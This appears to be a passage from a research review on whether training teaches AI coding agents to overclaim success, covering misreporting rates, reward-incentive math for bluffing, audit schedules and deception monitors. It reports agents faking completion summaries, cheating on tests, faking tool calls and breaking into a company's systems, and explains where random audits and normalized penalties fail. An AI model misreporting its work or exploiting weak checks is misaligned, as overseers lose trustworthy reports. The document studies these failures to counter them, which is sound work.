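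That is about 3,640 episodes. Even if each happened in a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would contain one. The method can find a false report only if the developer notices it and objects, so it misses the ones developers believe. The figure also includes honest mistakes, because an agent may not know that a feature fails on the developer's screen.

Tang and colleagues report that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became less frequent. The growing share does not necessarily mean the problem is getting worse, because it can rise when agents write less faulty code. Command-line sessions also became more common over the period, and misreporting makes up more of the episodes in those sessions (26.7%) than in code editors (20.4%). Within each type of session, the increase was not statistically significant.

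Developers publish some of their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 still overclaimed in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench reviews. Opus 5 had no deceptive runs in AgentDecept, but Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which it stated an answer confidently while unsure. Anthropic also describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

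OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that this misbehaviour sometimes included lying to users. The highest rate in OpenAI's chart was about 0.25% of real coding tasks from its employees. This is far below the benchmark rates, but these were ordinary tasks, and in many of them the model may have had nothing to hide.

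METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has looked mainly at cheating, which differs from false reporting, although an agent may do both. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* describes one of METR's evaluations. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, and warned that a sharp fall in such behaviour could mean models had learned to avoid detection.

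Smyth and colleagues also cite findings from METR's 2026 reports that agents cheated more on its hardest tasks and that some fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Because agents can fake tool calls, a check like OverclaimBench's works only if the agent cannot alter the record.

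### Why the rates do not identify a cause

Agents often give false accounts of long or obstructed work, even when nobody pressures them and an honest answer is available. This may be because training rewards apparent success, as Ryan Greenblatt suggests, but agents may also lose track of a long record or trust their subagents too much. In about 48% of the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the cause was not clear from the conversation.

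All of these studies tested finished models. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare the copies' reports, much as Williams and colleagues did with simulated user ratings. Smyth and colleagues say testing whether training pressure causes overclaiming was beyond the scope of their work.

Comparing versions of a model comes closer to isolating the effect of rewards, but new versions usually differ in data and size too. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found fewer confirmed false claims from GPT-6.1 Sol than from GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, the runs came from public submissions, and the researchers did not control the agent software. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when a file to download did not exist,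 which they credit to OpenAI's work to reduce deception. But it hid 62.5% of failures when the file-reading tool was broken.

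## Does training teach agents to claim success?

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that training is the main cause of many false or exaggerated reports. On tasks that are hard to check, graders reward work that looks successful, so models learn to make their work look successful. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it is mostly a jumble of habits that scored well in training, combined with motivated reasoning. It doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone.

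In a comment on the essay, Ronny Fernandez gives a shorter version of the argument. Training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On a hard-to-check task, a grader can't distinguish success from the appearance of success, so both earn the same reward. Looking successful takes less work, so models learn to do that.

Training will favour looking successful over really attempting the task only if looking successful earns more reward on average. If both strategies always earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and training would favour neither. Looking successful could earn more because real attempts sometimes fail visibly or run out of context, while a polished summary of partial work rarely does either.

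### What Greenblatt observed

Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on large, difficult tasks with little supervision. In one case, Opus 4.5 had to make a program interruptible and convert it to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't make the program interruptible, and it did no testing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. The agent's summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

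Another agent ran a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt also tried letting an agent stop only after it printed a sentence saying it had completed a checklist. The agent sometimes printed the sentence without completing the checklist.

The details fit the hypothesis fairly well. Agents tended to skip the parts of a task where they were most likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily check the result. They preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass over end-to-end tests of a whole system, perhaps because failing tests had meant low rewards in training. Cheating was most common on very hard tasks with no clean automatic score, and on some of these Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

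But this is one person's experience, and Greenblatt says that these uses are unusual and probably make the problems more common. Some of the behaviour may also have a different cause. Opus 4.5 often said it had finished just before it ran out of context. A model could learn to do this if training penalised long attempts or gave no reward to those that ran out of context. That would explain why the agent stopped early, but not why it failed to mention the unfinished work.

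Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Greenblatt expected similar behaviour to persist where checking is hardest, such as on questions on which human experts disagree.

### Limited ability, imitation and other explanations

An agent might misreport its work because it can't judge that work accurately. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how anyone could tell this apart from misrepresentation. Wei Dai draws a similar distinction between an AI that doesn't try very hard because it has other motives, such as appearing to succeed, and one that tries hard but makes innocent mistakes. Dai suggests the second problem could be more serious because it is harder to notice.

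Greenblatt accepts that many of the examples could involve limited ability. The best evidence against that explanation is that agents often admit a gap as soon as somebody asks about it. But the question may prompt the agent to check something it had lost track of, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent knew about the gap when it wrote the report. The machine-setup case is clearer because the error messages were already in the agent's record.

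Agents could also have learned to oversell from human writing. One reader had blamed confident wrong answers mainly on how rarely "I don't know" appears in internet text, but came to see apparent-success-seeking as a major factor too. Another pointed out that people in large organisations also hide mistakes and exaggerate, because looking competent helps them get hired and promoted. A model could learn the habit by imitating such people's reports, before any reinforcement learning. Greenblatt saw only finished models, so the essay's observations can't show whether the overselling came from imitation or from reinforcement learning.

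An AI company employee, whom other readers call Sam, accepts most of the essay's observations but objects to its emphasis. Sam argues that current models follow learned rules of thumb rather than working out how training operates and acting to get a high reward, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked directly. Sam acknowledges that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview concealed mistakes in rare cases. Greenblatt largely agrees with Sam, but thinks some OpenAI models did reason about their graders with moderate competence. Another reader disagrees with Sam and argues that the behaviour looks like a model trying as hard as it can to do whatever training would reward.

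Later training also provides some indirect evidence. Opus 4.7 came out a few days after the essay, and one reader found that it left fewer tasks partly finished. The reader had also heard from a company that supplies training environments that Anthropic had introduced new rules to prevent some of these problems. If so, changing the training helped, but the account is second-hand and the new model may differ in many other ways.

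A further reply connects the hypothesis to delay, since much of what seems hard to check is only hard to check now. A strategy memo may be almost impossible to grade on the day an agent writes it, but much easier six months later, when its predictions have come true or failed. The reader suggested that companies could collect this evidence by having the AI arrange to check back with the user after six weeks.

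A controlled experiment can at least show that the proposed mechanism works. One reader built a word game in which neighbouring words must form a common phrase. A language model trained on the game learned to insist that its phrases were very common even when they weren't, because this fooled the model that scored it. The trained model usually didn't mention this trick in its written reasoning.

### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

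In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when training should produce this kind of bluff. In one of their settings, a model must decide whether a short program is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this. Or it can answer CORRECT, which no finite set of tests can fully confirm. An answer of CORRECT earns b points whether or not it is true, and an answer of BUGGY earns r points if the counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't.

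Suppose the program has a bug. Answering CORRECT is then a bluff that earns b every time. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's chance of finding a valid counterexample, so it earns pr on average. If k of the n attempts in a GRPO group are bluffs, the group's average reward is

[kb + (n − k)pr]/n

Subtracting this average from each payoff gives the expected advantages:

Bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

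Honest attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

These always have opposite signs. Training favours honesty if pr/b > 1 and bluffing if pr/b < 1. The mix of answers in the group affects the size of the push but not its direction.

For example, suppose four of eight attempts are bluffs worth 1 point each, and three of the four honest attempts find a valid counterexample, so p = 0.75. The table shows the results for two rewards for a valid counterexample.

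| Quantity | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff ratio, pr/b | 0.90 | 1.125 |
| Average reward in the group | 0.95 | 1.0625 |
| Advantage of each bluff | +0.05 | −0.0625 |
| Advantage of each valid counterexample | +0.25 | +0.4375 |
| Advantage of the failed counterexample | −0.95 | −1.0625 |
| Average advantage of an honest attempt | −0.05 | +0.0625 |

Training still pushes the model towards bluffing when r = 1.2, even though a valid counterexample then gets a higher reward than a bluff. The model writes its verdict before the counterexample, so the word BUGGY gets the average advantage of all the honest attempts, including the failed one. Honest attempts and bluffs have the same average reward when the reward for a valid counterexample is 1/0.75, or about 1.33 points.

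If claimed success earns the same reward as proven success (r = b), a bluff earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the attempt might fail (p < 1). If both rewards are 1 point, the difference is 1 − p, so the incentive to bluff grows as the task gets harder. This may help explain why Greenblatt saw more overselling on difficult work.

### How well the threshold predicts training

Most of the experiments replace programs with logic puzzles, which researchers can generate and check exactly. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. If it doesn't, the honest answer is UNDERIVABLE, which the model must support by listing every statement that does follow. The researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for answering DERIVABLE without a proof, so that it would work like CORRECT in the programming task.

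A third setting is school mathematics, where "I don't know" is the safe answer. The usual scoring gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. Adding λ to every score turns this into the same comparison, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The threshold is then λ = p/(1 − p), or about 2.3 for a model that answers 70.1% of problems correctly. A penalty above the threshold should push the model towards saying "I don't know" even on problems it could solve.

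Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, using the model's success rate before training as p. They counted honesty as surviving if the model gave the honest verdict in at least 60% of the relevant cases at the end, and as collapsing if it did so in 20% or fewer. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. For six combinations, they found both a ratio at which honesty collapsed and a higher one at which it survived. The threshold of 1 lay between these in four cases and above both in the other two. Some of the gaps were wide, running from 0.95 to 2.00 for both programming models, so the evidence for a threshold at exactly 1 is weaker there. (These results apply when training only subtracts the group's average. In one of the puzzle settings, also dividing by the standard deviation would have moved the predicted threshold to r = b.)

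Honesty can survive when pr/b starts slightly below the threshold, because p changes during training. A checker rewards only valid work, so training also makes the model better at producing it. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the loss of honest attempts. In one set of puzzles, p started at 0.77 and pr/b at 0.95. In all four runs, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%. But p rose to about 0.87, which brought the ratio to about 1.07, and honesty recovered to between 68% and 85%. At a starting ratio of 0.80, the model almost stopped making honest attempts before it had improved enough, and honesty collapsed.

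To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control, which they call a lottery, that rewards the honest verdict at random, whether or not the supporting work is valid. The probability of reward equals the model's original success rate, so the average reward for an honest verdict starts out the same as with the checker, but better work doesn't raise it. In nine pairs of runs that started below the threshold, honesty survived in five of the checker runs, collapsed in two and ended in between in two. It collapsed in all nine lottery runs. The initial average reward therefore can't explain the difference, which depended on whether better work was rewarded more.

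The threshold also shifts because of the cases in which CORRECT really is correct. As training teaches the model to give that answer for sound programs, it makes the same answer more likely for buggy ones. The fuller condition for honesty to rise is

pr/b > 1 + κ

where κ (kappa) measures this extra pull towards the bluff, and p is now the current success rate, weighted towards the cases where the model still gives both verdicts. The pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles on the right answer for sound programs. Runs just above the basic threshold can therefore become less honest before they recover. In the puzzles, runs with starting ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to at least 94%.

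When the researchers removed sound programs from training, the early fall disappeared, but the model soon called every sound program buggy. It had previously called 80% of them correct.

### Paying too much for honesty

A larger reward for finding bugs can produce false alarms for the same reason. Rewarding a model for answering BUGGY on faulty programs also makes it more likely to give that answer on sound ones. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this effect would outweigh the opposite effect of training on sound programs once pr/b passed about 2.2. The table shows the share of sound programs that each model called correct.

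| Stage | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 74% |
| After training at pr/b = 2 | 79% | 78% |
| After training at pr/b = 3 | 45% | 52% |

At the higher ratio, the models caught 93% and 87% of the buggy programs. A test that used only buggy programs would have made this training look very successful. Each model had only one run at each ratio, but both models moved in the predicted direction.

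Something similar may happen in commercial use. One of Greenblatt's readers, who runs a security company, said that AI models that find no real faults in a customer's code tend to report trivial ones, such as a page's reliance on Google Analytics. Excessive rewards for finding faults would produce this kind of error, but nobody has shown that they are the cause here.

### Generous, then cut

Bottman and Oblomkov used these results to design a training schedule. A developer first gives a large reward for checked honest work, until the model improves at it. The developer then lowers the reward. The lower reward would have favoured bluffing at the start, but it now favours honesty because the model succeeds more often. Bottman and Oblomkov tried the schedule on puzzles whose proofs had two or three levels. The ratios in the table are calculated from the original model's success rate.

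| Puzzles | Final pr/b | Honesty when trained at that ratio from the start | Honesty after a generous first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.95 | Fell to 6–48%, ended at 68–85% | Stayed at 89–99% |
| Three levels | 0.92 | Fell to 4–15%, ended at 20–47% | Stayed at 67% or above, ended at 78–82% |

For the three-level puzzles, the first phase rewarded only answers with valid support, not bluffs. This raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, so the later ratio of 0.92 becomes 1.07 when calculated for the improved model. The two-level result comes from a single run, and the three later runs on three-level puzzles all started from the same improved model.

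Checking mattered in the first phase too. When the researchers used the lottery instead of checking for the two-level puzzles, the model's success rate didn't improve. Its honesty dipped to 29% after the cut but ended at 83%.

The models that learned to bluff still had the relevant knowledge. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish derivable two-level puzzles from underivable ones. In the ten models whose honesty later collapsed, the probe still ranked a derivable puzzle above an underivable one at least 92% of the time. Training can therefore lead a model to give false reports that look like limited ability from the outside. The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

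### What this means for late harm

*Honesty Is a Race* studies payoffs, not delay. The checker gives its result immediately, and nothing happens to the buggy program afterwards. The models are also small (about 3 billion parameters in most experiments), and they choose between two fixed verdicts instead of writing an open-ended report.

The comparison between b and pr still applies, because it doesn't depend on why a false claim goes unpunished. In the experiment, the reward never depends on whether a program called CORRECT is actually correct. In the empty-list case, the failure comes weeks after training has scored the attempt. In both cases, the claim of success earns its full reward. Later evidence would change the incentive only if it lowered the reward for the false claim, as an audit could.

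The incentive to falsely claim success may be stronger for agents that write reports. In the experiment, an honest answer can earn r because it includes work that a checker can verify. An agent that honestly reports that it couldn't finish has no such work to show, and would earn nothing under many scoring systems.

### Promises and beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) directly changed what larger models believed a grader wanted, to test whether the models act on those beliefs. They used checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

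The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The models then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
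|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The late checkpoint followed the grader's supposed preference even though OpenAI's leaders had the opposite preference in the documents, and it often explained this choice in its written reasoning.

Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model might not believe an odd preference stated in its instructions or might recognise it as a test. When they put such a conflict in the instructions, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and chose the answer it thought the testers wanted.

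Training could also make a model more responsive to any preference it reads about. To check this, the researchers averaged results over 14 coding tests that involved harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve a grader. The trend varied from test to test, but the average suggests that training increased the influence of graders in particular.

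This experiment is better evidence about training than Greenblatt's observations, because it compares the same model at two stages of training. It also supports Greenblatt's view that some OpenAI models took account of their graders. But the experiment didn't include a version of o3 trained with different rewards, so it can't show that hard-to-check tasks caused the change. The checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released, and o3 is now old. The late checkpoint's 9% rate also shows that the learned tendency doesn't always lead to dishonesty, since the model kept most of its promises when it believed that the grader valued them.

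### Weak tests that did not teach cheating

Rewarding wrong work doesn't always make it more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 programming tasks. One version earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data.

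The weak tests did reward faulty code. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and confirmed that the program was wrong in about 48% of them. The others could reflect problems in the tests themselves. In two other families of small models, the confirmed shares were 45% and 63%.

Yet the two versions ended up almost equally good at new tasks. The version trained on stronger tests was ahead by 0.20 percentage points, with a likely upper limit of 0.75 points. False passes stayed at about their starting rate in two of the three model families and became less common in the third. Training for twice as many steps did not make them more common. The untrained models made the same mistakes, and the programs showed no signs of deliberate cheating.

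Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models already made and did not teach the models to exploit the tests. Zhang reached this interpretation after seeing the results, and it was not a registered prediction. It is still useful because Zhang compared the trained models with the same models before training, which shows that training can reward a mistake without having caused it.

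The rewards help explain why Zhang's result differs from Bottman and Oblomkov's. In Zhang's tasks, a correct program also passes the weak tests, so a faulty program that passes gets no more reward than a correct one. No single trick would have worked across tasks either, since all 55 wrong programs in the largest group of false passes were different. In *Honesty Is a Race*, by contrast, the word CORRECT gets a reward on every buggy program, while honest attempts often fail.

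An agent's claim that it has finished is closer to the word CORRECT, because the agent can use much the same sentence after any task. Zhang's models wrote programs without reporting on them, so the study doesn't test whether weak checks make such claims more common. It also doesn't show what larger models would do over longer training. Zhang cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models exploited written scoring guides more as training went on.

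## Do later or stronger checks make agents report more truthfully?

A trainer who suspects that agents overclaim can check later, when more consequences have appeared; check more strongly, for example by running more tests as soon as the work ends; or check the report against the record of what the agent did. These checks catch different failures. A later check would find the empty-list bug, and so would a stronger one on the first day. Comparing the report with the record would miss it, because the record did show a passing test. But if an agent opens 25 files and claims to have reviewed 40, a trainer who makes that comparison will see the false claim immediately, while one who waits for trouble may never find out.

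There is good evidence that stronger checks can reduce cheating, and some evidence that checking reports makes them more honest. There is hardly any evidence on whether checking later helps by itself.

### The ideal experiment

To measure the effect of later checks alone, researchers would train several copies of one model on the same tasks and vary only when each copy is scored. In a simulated software project, they could score one copy when the tests finish, another after ten later changes to the same code, and a third after fifty. They would then give every copy new tasks and compare its final reports with the records of its work.

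Delaying a check would by itself change almost nothing. If the trainer runs the same tests but delivers the results a month late, the rollouts get the same rewards and advantages. The only difference is that the model may have changed in the meantime. A later check can change what the model learns only if it reveals something new. The experiment would therefore need another copy of the model, trained with an early check that finds the same faults immediately. If this copy became as honest as the one trained with the later check, the benefit would come from the information rather than the delay.

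The tasks would also have to be hard or tedious enough for some attempts to fall short. As Smyth and colleagues point out, if a model always does the work it reports during training, the score never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it.

A model that finishes more tasks has fewer failures to misreport, so its overclaims could become rarer even if its honesty hasn't changed. Researchers could control for this by giving every copy the same saved records of unfinished work and asking it to write the report.

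Nobody appears to have published such an experiment as of early December 2026. The table ranks the nearest evidence, starting with the closest.

| Method | What the researchers varied | Trained on it? | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings | Rating before or after a simulated outcome | Yes | Mainly customers' satisfaction and results |
| Whole-record checks | Whether a monitor searches the record for deception | Yes | Honesty of accounts, use of forbidden tools |
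| Confessions | A separate reward for an honest second report | Yes | Honesty of that second report |
| Budgeted audits | Which attempts get a strong check, and the penalty | Yes | Cheating |
| Delayed corrections | Correction immediately or after a delay | No | Errors in agents' beliefs |
| Delayed pressure | When an order from someone in authority arrives | No | Deceptive reports |

Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings come closest to testing whether later checks make reports more truthful, but the ratings were better informed as well as later, so the two effects can't be separated. Bansal and colleagues also trained on a late score, the profit at the end of a quarter, but they measured business results rather than the agents' reports.

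The last two experiments vary timing without training any models. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) starts groups of agents from the same questions and answers and varies only how late the verification comes. In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues delayed an order that put pressure on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model deceived the user in all 24 runs when the order was present from the start, and in 12 of 23 when it arrived at turn 2. But they had chosen these tasks because the model had deceived the user on them, so some drop was likely on any rerun.

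### How often must a trainer audit?

An audit is a strong check that a trainer runs on only some rollouts. Suppose an agent has failed at a task and can either admit it or fake success. Admitting it earns b. Faking success earns a if nobody audits the attempt and c if somebody does. If the trainer audits a random fraction q of apparent successes, a false success earns on average

(1 − q)a + qc

This is less than b only if

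q > (a − b)/(a − c)

The numerator is what the agent gains by getting away with it, and the denominator is what it loses by getting caught instead. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a = 3.5 and b = 0.5 in one experiment. The table shows the audit rate these numbers would require for different values of c.

| Reward for a caught false success (c) | Audit rate above which faking stops paying |
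|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as an honest failure | Never; at 100% the two pay the same |
| −2.5 | 50% |
| −5.5 | 33% |
| −11.5 | 20% |
| −26.5 | 10% |

Like the pr/b threshold that Bottman and Oblomkov tested, this condition compares average payoffs. It uses an honest failure as the alternative because an agent that always claims success loses nothing when the work succeeded. If faking instead replaces an honest attempt, the required rate is lower because the attempt might have earned the payoff a. The new rate is the original rate multiplied by the attempt's chance of failing. With a 60% chance of failure and c = −2.5, the required rate drops from 50% to 30%.

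### Audits in two coding environments

Li, Wang and colleagues tested how best to use a limited number of audits. They trained small models with GRPO in two environments where cheating was already common. In each, a weak verifier scored every attempt, and a strong verifier could examine any attempt the weak one had accepted.

In the first environment, a 4-billion-parameter model solved programming problems from the website LeetCode. If an answer defined its own test function, the weak verifier ran that function, so a cheating answer could pass its own test but fail the problem's real tests, which served as the strong verifier. In the second environment, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model had to write an expression that combined given numbers to reach a target. It could cheat by changing the target in its solution file to whatever its expression produced. The strong verifier checked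 the expression against the original numbers and target.

About a quarter of attempts were cheats at the start. Training then continued for 40 steps, with an audit budget that covered 33% of the accepted attempts in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. A caught cheat scored −2.5 in LeetCode and −0.8 in Countdown-Code. With these penalties, the threshold for random audits is 50% in both environments, well above the budget.

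| What the trainer audited | Cheating in last 10 steps, LeetCode | Cheating in last 10 steps, Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.4% | – |
| Random single attempts | 45.6–55.8% | – |
| Random groups | 36.3–51.7% | 50.1% |
| Groups with the fewest accepted attempts | 0–0.2% | Below 1% |
| Every accepted attempt | 0% | 0.1% |

The ranges come from three training runs, but the Countdown-Code figures for random groups and for auditing everything come from a single run. Random audits failed, as expected from the condition. Under the same budget rule, auditing the groups with the fewest accepted attempts nearly eliminated cheating, and in LeetCode it used about half as many strong checks. The budget was a share of accepted attempts, so it shrank as the cheats disappeared.

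The choice of which groups to audit matters because GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. In a LeetCode group of 16, an accepted attempt has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one accepted, 1.68 if four are accepted, 0.56 if twelve are, and zero if all sixteen are. An uncaught cheat is therefore reinforced most strongly when few other attempts are accepted, and auditing such a group takes only a few checks. The trainer audits these groups first and in full, so the audit rate for cheats in them is close to 100%, although the average across all groups is 33%.

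This method still needs a minimum budget. A budget of 10% left cheating at 40% and 45% in two LeetCode runs, while 20% brought it below 0.3%.

The model also did this on problems it could solve. After random group audits, between 84% and 95% of its LeetCode answers defined their own test function, including nearly all the correct ones. Defining the function carried no penalty when the code was right and helped when it was wrong, and the same is true of claiming success on every task.

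### A caught cheat must score below an honest failure

Giving a caught cheating attempt the same score as an honest failure can remove the incentive to cheat in GRPO without discouraging cheating. For example, if a group of 16 attempts contains four caught cheating attempts and twelve honest failures, all 16 get the same score. Without division by the standard deviation, each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group mean, which is zero here, so the group provides no training signal against cheating.

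| Reward for each cheat | Group average | Advantage of each cheat | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (caught, scored as a failure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (caught, scored below a failure) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

In the middle row, all sixteen attempts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that group, but training still reinforces uncaught cheats in other groups. The last row exactly reverses the original push. Li, Wang and colleagues get this effect by setting c = 2b − a, which puts the reward for a caught cheat as far below the reward for an honest failure as the reward for an uncaught cheat is above it.

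In LeetCode, they audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted attempts at each step. When a caught cheat scored 0.5, cheating ended at 46.4%, no better than the 42.5% that resulted from auditing eight random groups. When it scored −2.5, cheating ended at 0.04%. Each figure comes from one run. Even auditing every accepted attempt left between 1.4% and 21.1% of answers cheating across three runs when a caught cheat scored 0.5, and none when it scored −2.5. (The milder score has some effect because many groups also contain correct answers. These raise the average, so a caught cheat falls below it.)

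The same goes for reports: a false claim that somebody catches must score below an honest admission of failure.

### Why normalization blunts a rare heavy penalty

According to the audit condition, a trainer who can check only a few attempts can make up for it with a heavier penalty. The original GRPO undermines this because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A huge penalty also makes the standard deviation huge. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that in a group of K attempts, no advantage can fall below

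−(K − 1)/√K

For a group of eight, the limit is −2.47. As one attempt's penalty grows without bound, its advantage approaches this limit, and each of the other seven approaches +1/√8, or about +0.35. Those seven can include cheats that the trainer did not catch. (The first section's figure of −2.65 for a lone failure among eight uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

In Countdown-Code, a trainer who audits a random 28% of attempts would have to score a caught cheat at −5.94 to give cheats an average reward of −0.8. If a group has four cheats and four honest failures, and the trainer catches one cheat, then after normalization the caught cheat has an advantage of −2.42, each uncaught cheat +0.59 and each honest failure +0.17. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, the cheats' advantage is close to zero. In one training run each, this method left cheating at 19.1%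 with normalization and 0.8% without it.

Normalization also reverses the result in the earlier example of a shortcut that gains 1 point and has a 5% chance of losing 30. Without normalization, in groups of four shortcuts and four careful attempts, the shortcuts' combined advantage averaged −1, so training discouraged them. With normalization, their combined advantage is +3.7 in a group without a loss and only −1.2 in a group with one loss, and the average across groups is about +2.8. Training would then favour the shortcut, even if every loss arrived in time and nobody discounted it.

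Waiting for real damage is like relying on random audits at a low rate. If one hidden fault in ten comes to light before the trainer's deadline, and the other rewards match those in the LeetCode experiment, a false report of success stops benefiting the agent only when the penalty lowers the score for a discovered one below −26.5. Normalization would cancel most of that penalty's effect.

One way around the cap, from Sakib and colleagues, is to calculate how an audit changes a group's normalized advantages and then divide that change by the audit rate. The cap doesn't apply because the division comes after normalization. With random group audits, this method kept cheating below 3.5% in every run that Li, Wang and colleagues report, in both environments. However, in Countdown-Code the models solved 8 to 11.5 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained by auditing the groups with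 the fewest accepted attempts. Dividing by a small audit rate magnifies the effect of a few audits, which makes each update noisier, and this seems to have reduced the models' skill.

These experiments are strong evidence that a strong check aimed at a known form of cheating can stop it, but weaker evidence about anything else. The models were small, training lasted only 40 steps, and the strong verifier was easy to run, immediate and assumed to be always right. More importantly, neither task required the models to describe their work, so Li, Wang and colleagues measured whether the models cheated, not whether they reported truthfully. Stopping the cheating removes one thing a model might misreport, but the model might still describe unfinished work as finished.

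### Checking the whole record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, measured what agents say about their conduct. Their method adds two language models to training, a monitor and a verifier. The monitor reads the agent's whole record, including its tool calls, and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or finds no problem. An accusation must quote the agent's behaviour and the evidence against it, and explain how the two conflict. The verifier checks that both quotations appear in the record and support the accusation.

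A confirmed accusation earns the monitor a reward and costs the agent a penalty, so the agent's score is

task reward − λ × penalty

where λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. When task rewards run from 0 to 1, a λ above 1 makes a fully confirmed deception cost more than any success could earn. If the monitor catches only some deceptions, the audit condition requires a larger λ: at a catch rate of 80%, it must exceed 1.25. The monitor also learns during training, while the verifier stays fixed.

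In the first test, the agent played a professional whose private work log described a serious mistake or deliberate misconduct, such as leaving a back door in a customer's code, and the customer asked what had gone wrong. In the second, the agent answered questions by searching the web and had to cite its sources, but it had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The table shows how often the agents gave deceptive accounts in the first test, and how often they used the forbidden tool and presented the answer as the result of ordinary research in the second.

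| Model | Deceptive accounts: untrained | Ordinary training | Whole-record checks | Hidden tool use: ordinary training | Whole-record checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% | 6.3% | 14.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% | 9.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0% |

The first test comes close to isolating honesty, because the log fixes what the agent supposedly did and only its account can vary. Whole-record checks made those accounts much more honest in all three models. The reward model in ordinary training also received the full record, including the log, so access to the evidence wasn't enough. The improvement came from rewarding a monitor for finding contradictions. When Li, Liu and colleagues used the same accusation format and verifier but did not train the monitor, 22% to 97% of accounts remained deceptive.

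The second test provides less evidence about reporting. Ordinary training led agents to use the forbidden tool in nearly every episode, and most of them disclosed it. With whole-record checks, they stopped using it, so they had no forbidden tool use to disclose. They also answered 38% to 47% of the questions correctly without the tool, compared with 16% to 33% for the untrained models, so they improved at the task while behaving honestly.

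The role-play figures warrant some caution. The agents had only read about their misconduct, not committed it. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the accounts and agreed with people in 93.3% of 480 samples. The results after whole-record training are uncertain by about 18 points either way. The paper also states that ordinary training drove deception to nearly 100% on every task, but in the role-play that training lowered the rate in two of the three models.

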